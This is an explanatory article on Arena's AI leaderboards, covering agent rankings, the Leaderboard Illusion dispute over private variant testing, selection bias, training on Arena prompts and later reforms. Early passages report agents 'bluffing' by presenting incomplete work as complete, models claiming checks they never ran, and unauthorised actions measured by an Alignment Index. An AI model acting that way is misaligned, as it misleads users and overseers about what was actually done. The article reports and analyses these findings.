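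The Arena also publishes narrower rankings for difficult questions. Its hard-prompts category covers about a third of all prompts. Arena Expert, added in November 2025, keeps only the 5.5% that show the most specific and demanding reasoning, and eight other rankings cover occupational fields such as medicine and law. These filters select questions without selecting for voters' expertise, so if a cardiologist and a patient paste in the same test results, their votes count equally.

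Agent Mode moves further away from voting. Its users hand over whole jobs, such as building a website, to an AI agent that can run programs and search the web. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and compares each model's average results with the average across all models. The first ranking, in June 2026, combined five measures:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
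- whether the agent fixed mistakes to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

The first three measures still depend on the user's opinion. Random assignment makes the comparison between models fairer, but users can still approve work that only looks finished. Arena found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". The fifth measure, "tool hallucination", doesn't detect bluffing either, because it covers only calls to tools that don't exist.

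In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which does cover false claims that models make about their work. It compares 27 models over 90,000 agent sessions on unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Even leading models sometimes claimed to have done checks they had never done.

The main agent rankings still include users' reactions. Arena's *Coding Index* (November 2026) combined task completion, praise versus complaint, response to corrections and reliability with commands. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 1,487 points, 158 more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Sonnet scored slightly higher on task completion (1,346 against 1,338). Fable's lead therefore came from the other three measures, including how often users praised the agent rather than complained.

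## Did the Arena's rules favour large companies, and can models be tuned to it?

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's ranking was unfair, mainly because a few large companies could test many private variants and publish only the best score. They studied about 2 million battles and the ranking history of 243 models. Careful voting can't correct for some companies getting many more attempts than others. The same large companies also received most of the visitors' prompts, which they could use for training.

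*The Leaderboard Illusion* came out in April 2025 and later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, disputed much of it in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Arena-Hard is involved in the dispute only as the test used in one experiment.

Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena with its Command and Aya models, so they had a stake in the result. They disclose the affiliation, and say they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of their models less often than proprietary ones. They also had evidence that most outsiders lack, including the prompts the Arena had sent to Cohere's models.

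### Private testing

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site, asking the anonymous models who they were. (The Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the rankings.) The answers suggested that 27 private variants came from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Another 16 from Meta appeared only in the separate ranking for models that can read images. The researchers found none from academic labs.

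A model's own account of who made it isn't fully reliable, and several that called themselves ChatGPT were LMArena's own experiments. The period also included the run-up to Llama 4's release, so Meta's count of 27 was probably higher than usual. But LMArena did not dispute that figure, and private testing was clearly routine. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests in total, alongside about 400 public models.

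LMArena denied favouring anyone. In March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models, and it said any company could submit as many variants as the system had room for. Large companies submitted more, it said, because they built more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

The Cohere figure is a weak defence. Cohere learned about the practice only when it complained to the organisers in November 2024, and it submitted its first private variants as part of the study. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every company may test several variants, which suggests the existing rules didn't make this clear. Labs that didn't know about the option couldn't use it, even though there is no evidence that LMArena turned any company away.

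### How much does it help to publish only the best score?

Suppose a company tests N variants that are all equally good. Their measured scores will still differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is no higher than x. The probability that all N scores are no higher than x is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, which is smaller. Singh and colleagues use this to show that the best score exceeds a typical one, on average, by

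∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

The selection bias is always positive if there are at least two variants and the scores vary at all, but the proof does not show that it is large.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants overstates its true score by 1.54 standard errors on average. The figure rises to 1.87 for twenty variants and 2.25 for fifty. With roughly 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is 10 points. So if ten variants all deserve a score of 1,400, the company can expect the highest to score about 1,415.

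After the release, new visitors vote on the chosen variant, and chance no longer tends to raise its score. If it receives another 2,000 votes and the Arena pools them with the first 1,200, the expected overstatement falls from 15 points to about 6. It approaches zero as more votes arrive. This is LMArena's main defence, and it is correct for chance errors. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points given by the simple calculation.

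The first version of the paper put the gain at more than 100 points. According to LMArena, that figure came from drawing random numbers around an average of 1,200, with a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because a wider spread produces a larger gain.

In the second version, Singh and colleagues simulate battles and calculate the scores with the Bradley-Terry model. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the text, but the summary box for the same section still has about 100 points from 10 variants. The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because fewer variants can't produce a larger gain. If the scores are normally distributed, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while 100 points from 10 variants would require about 65.

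| Estimated gain | Where it comes from | Chance of beating an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points | LMArena's analysis, 50 variants | 52% |
| 50 points | Singh and colleagues' text, 20 variants | 57% |
| 100 points | Singh and colleagues' summary box, 10 variants | 64% |

Cohere also tried this on the real Arena. It submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model that can read images, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is right, because with margins of about 20 points either way, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly one time in four. But Singh and colleagues' complaint is that a company can choose the higher score, which it can do even when the gap is only noise.

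Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Cohere had considered both good enough to release. Chance alone would produce a 38-point gap only about 3% of the time, so some of the difference is probably real.

A variant that voters truly prefer will keep its lead however many new votes it receives. LMArena sees this as a benefit, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model", and argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model. This argument assumes that whatever pleases the Arena's voters is an improvement. A company with 27 variants can find the one whose tone and formatting suit those voters best, and Llama 4 Maverick shows how far such a version can differ from the one the public gets.

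Singh and colleagues showed that the rules let companies gain from selection. They could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so their work does not show how many points Meta or Google gained.

### Training on Arena data

A company that runs a model on its own servers also receives every prompt that visitors send to it through the Arena. Makers of models hosted elsewhere could ask LMArena for only 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. These shares are based on the number of battles, and the prompts in them partly overlap because each battle sends the same prompt to two models.

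A company that tests more private variants collects a larger share of the Arena's prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. Old prompts also help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To measure what such data is worth, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The copies had the same number of training steps but different proportions of Arena data, with the rest coming from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy then answered the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

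| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain reported in the paper's abstract. MMLU scores fell slightly, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to the Arena and may come from overfitting.

The first half of the result is convincing, because a rise of 26 percentage points is far too large to be noise from 500 prompts. The evidence for overfitting is weaker. MMLU tests factual knowledge, which practice at answering chat requests is unlikely to improve much, so a model could become much more useful to ordinary users without scoring higher. Open-ended requests from another source, such as a company's own customers, would have been a better comparison. Training of this kind also teaches a model to imitate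 example answers, so the copies may have learned a style that the AI judge scores highly.

LMArena rejected the experiment as evidence about the Arena because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. That argument is awkward for LMArena because Chiang, one of its leaders, is a joint first author of the Arena-Hard paper, whose abstract reports the benchmark's 98.6% correlation with human rankings.

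Even so, LMArena has a point, because the correlation describes models that already existed. Those models differed mainly in general ability, which raises both scores, so the correlation doesn't show that anything that raises one score will raise the other. Children with large vocabularies tend to understand what they read, for example, but a child who memorises the word list for a vocabulary test will improve much more on the test than in reading. Training on Arena prompts could have a similar effect if it mostly teaches a model what the AI judge rewards.

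A rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would be a gain of about 200 points on the Arena's scale. Singh and colleagues did not test whether human votes would show a similar gain. They did show that a developer with enough Arena data can raise a model's Arena-Hard score considerably without any special effort to optimise the training, which is a weakness of Arena-Hard itself.

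### Sampling and removal of models

How much data a company gets depends partly on how often the Arena shows its models. For each company, Singh and colleagues found the highest share of a single day's battles that any one of its models reached. It was 34% for Google and for OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. This measure exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Google and OpenAI had many more models in the sample and so more chances of an unusually high day. But LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use.

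The Arena had also stopped showing most older models. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost disappeared from battles, although only 47 were on the official list of retired models. This affected open models somewhat more (87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones) than proprietary models (80%). Removal can distort the ranking when visitors' requests change over time. A model removed before coding questions became common keeps a score based on the older mix of requests, and its results still influence the scores of the models it faced.

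The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models in the data. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. Most of the gap is because the lower figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. The second version of the paper lists 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%.

### What has changed since

Singh and colleagues asked for five reforms. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, meets one of them in full:

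| Reform demanded | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Arena gives private results only to the company. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. The only limit is the system's capacity. |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. |
| Choose the pairs of models that reduce uncertainty fastest | Not adopted in this form. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions. |
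| List all removed models | Adopted. Arena keeps a public list. |

LMArena made three promises in 2025 and has largely kept them. Its policy now makes clear that companies may test several variants, and there is a public list of retired models. The third promise was to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The current rule is broader, because it covers every model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but vaguer, because it requires only "enough" new votes.

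The new rules reduce the effect of lucky scores, but companies can still select among variants. A company can withdraw an unreleased variant at any time, and the public never learns its score. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the result. Arena guarantees only that 20% of battles will be between public models, so unreleased ones may take part in up to 80%.

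Under a stricter rule, companies that want a model ranked before its official release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes it if the two differ. This would have caught a case like Llama 4 Maverick if Meta had presented the experimental version as the coming release.

Arena now reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores. This addresses only part of the complaint, because rarely shown models still have larger margins of error and their makers still get less data. The exceptions to equal sampling have also become harder to check. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) named new and leading models as examples, but the later version omits the examples.

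### Revenue from the companies it ranks

The Arena began as a university project, but the AI developers whose models it ranks are now also its customers. The company incorporated in April 2025, the month the paper came out (The Next Web, 2026), and launched its first commercial product that September. According to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*, it earns its money from evaluations for AI labs and other businesses, and users of these evaluations include OpenAI, Google and xAI. Pulse 2.0 also reports that Arena's annualised revenue, which projects the current rate over a full year, passed $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after the launch.

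Reuters reported in January 2026 that the company behind Chatbot Arena had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, about three times its value eight months earlier. In October it raised another $200 million from a group led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to Preqin's company profile, *Arena*.

None of this shows that a customer has bought a better rank. Singh and colleagues' data ends in April 2025, before Arena had a product to sell, so paid evaluations can't explain the patterns they found. But the revenue gives Arena a reason to keep its largest customers happy, and they would probably dislike a rule that forced them to publish every disappointing score.

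Arena points out that its ranking code is open and that anyone can use its published data to audit the results. This is a safeguard for the public scores, but it doesn't cover private testing. Singh and colleagues found that the published data left out the battles of private variants.
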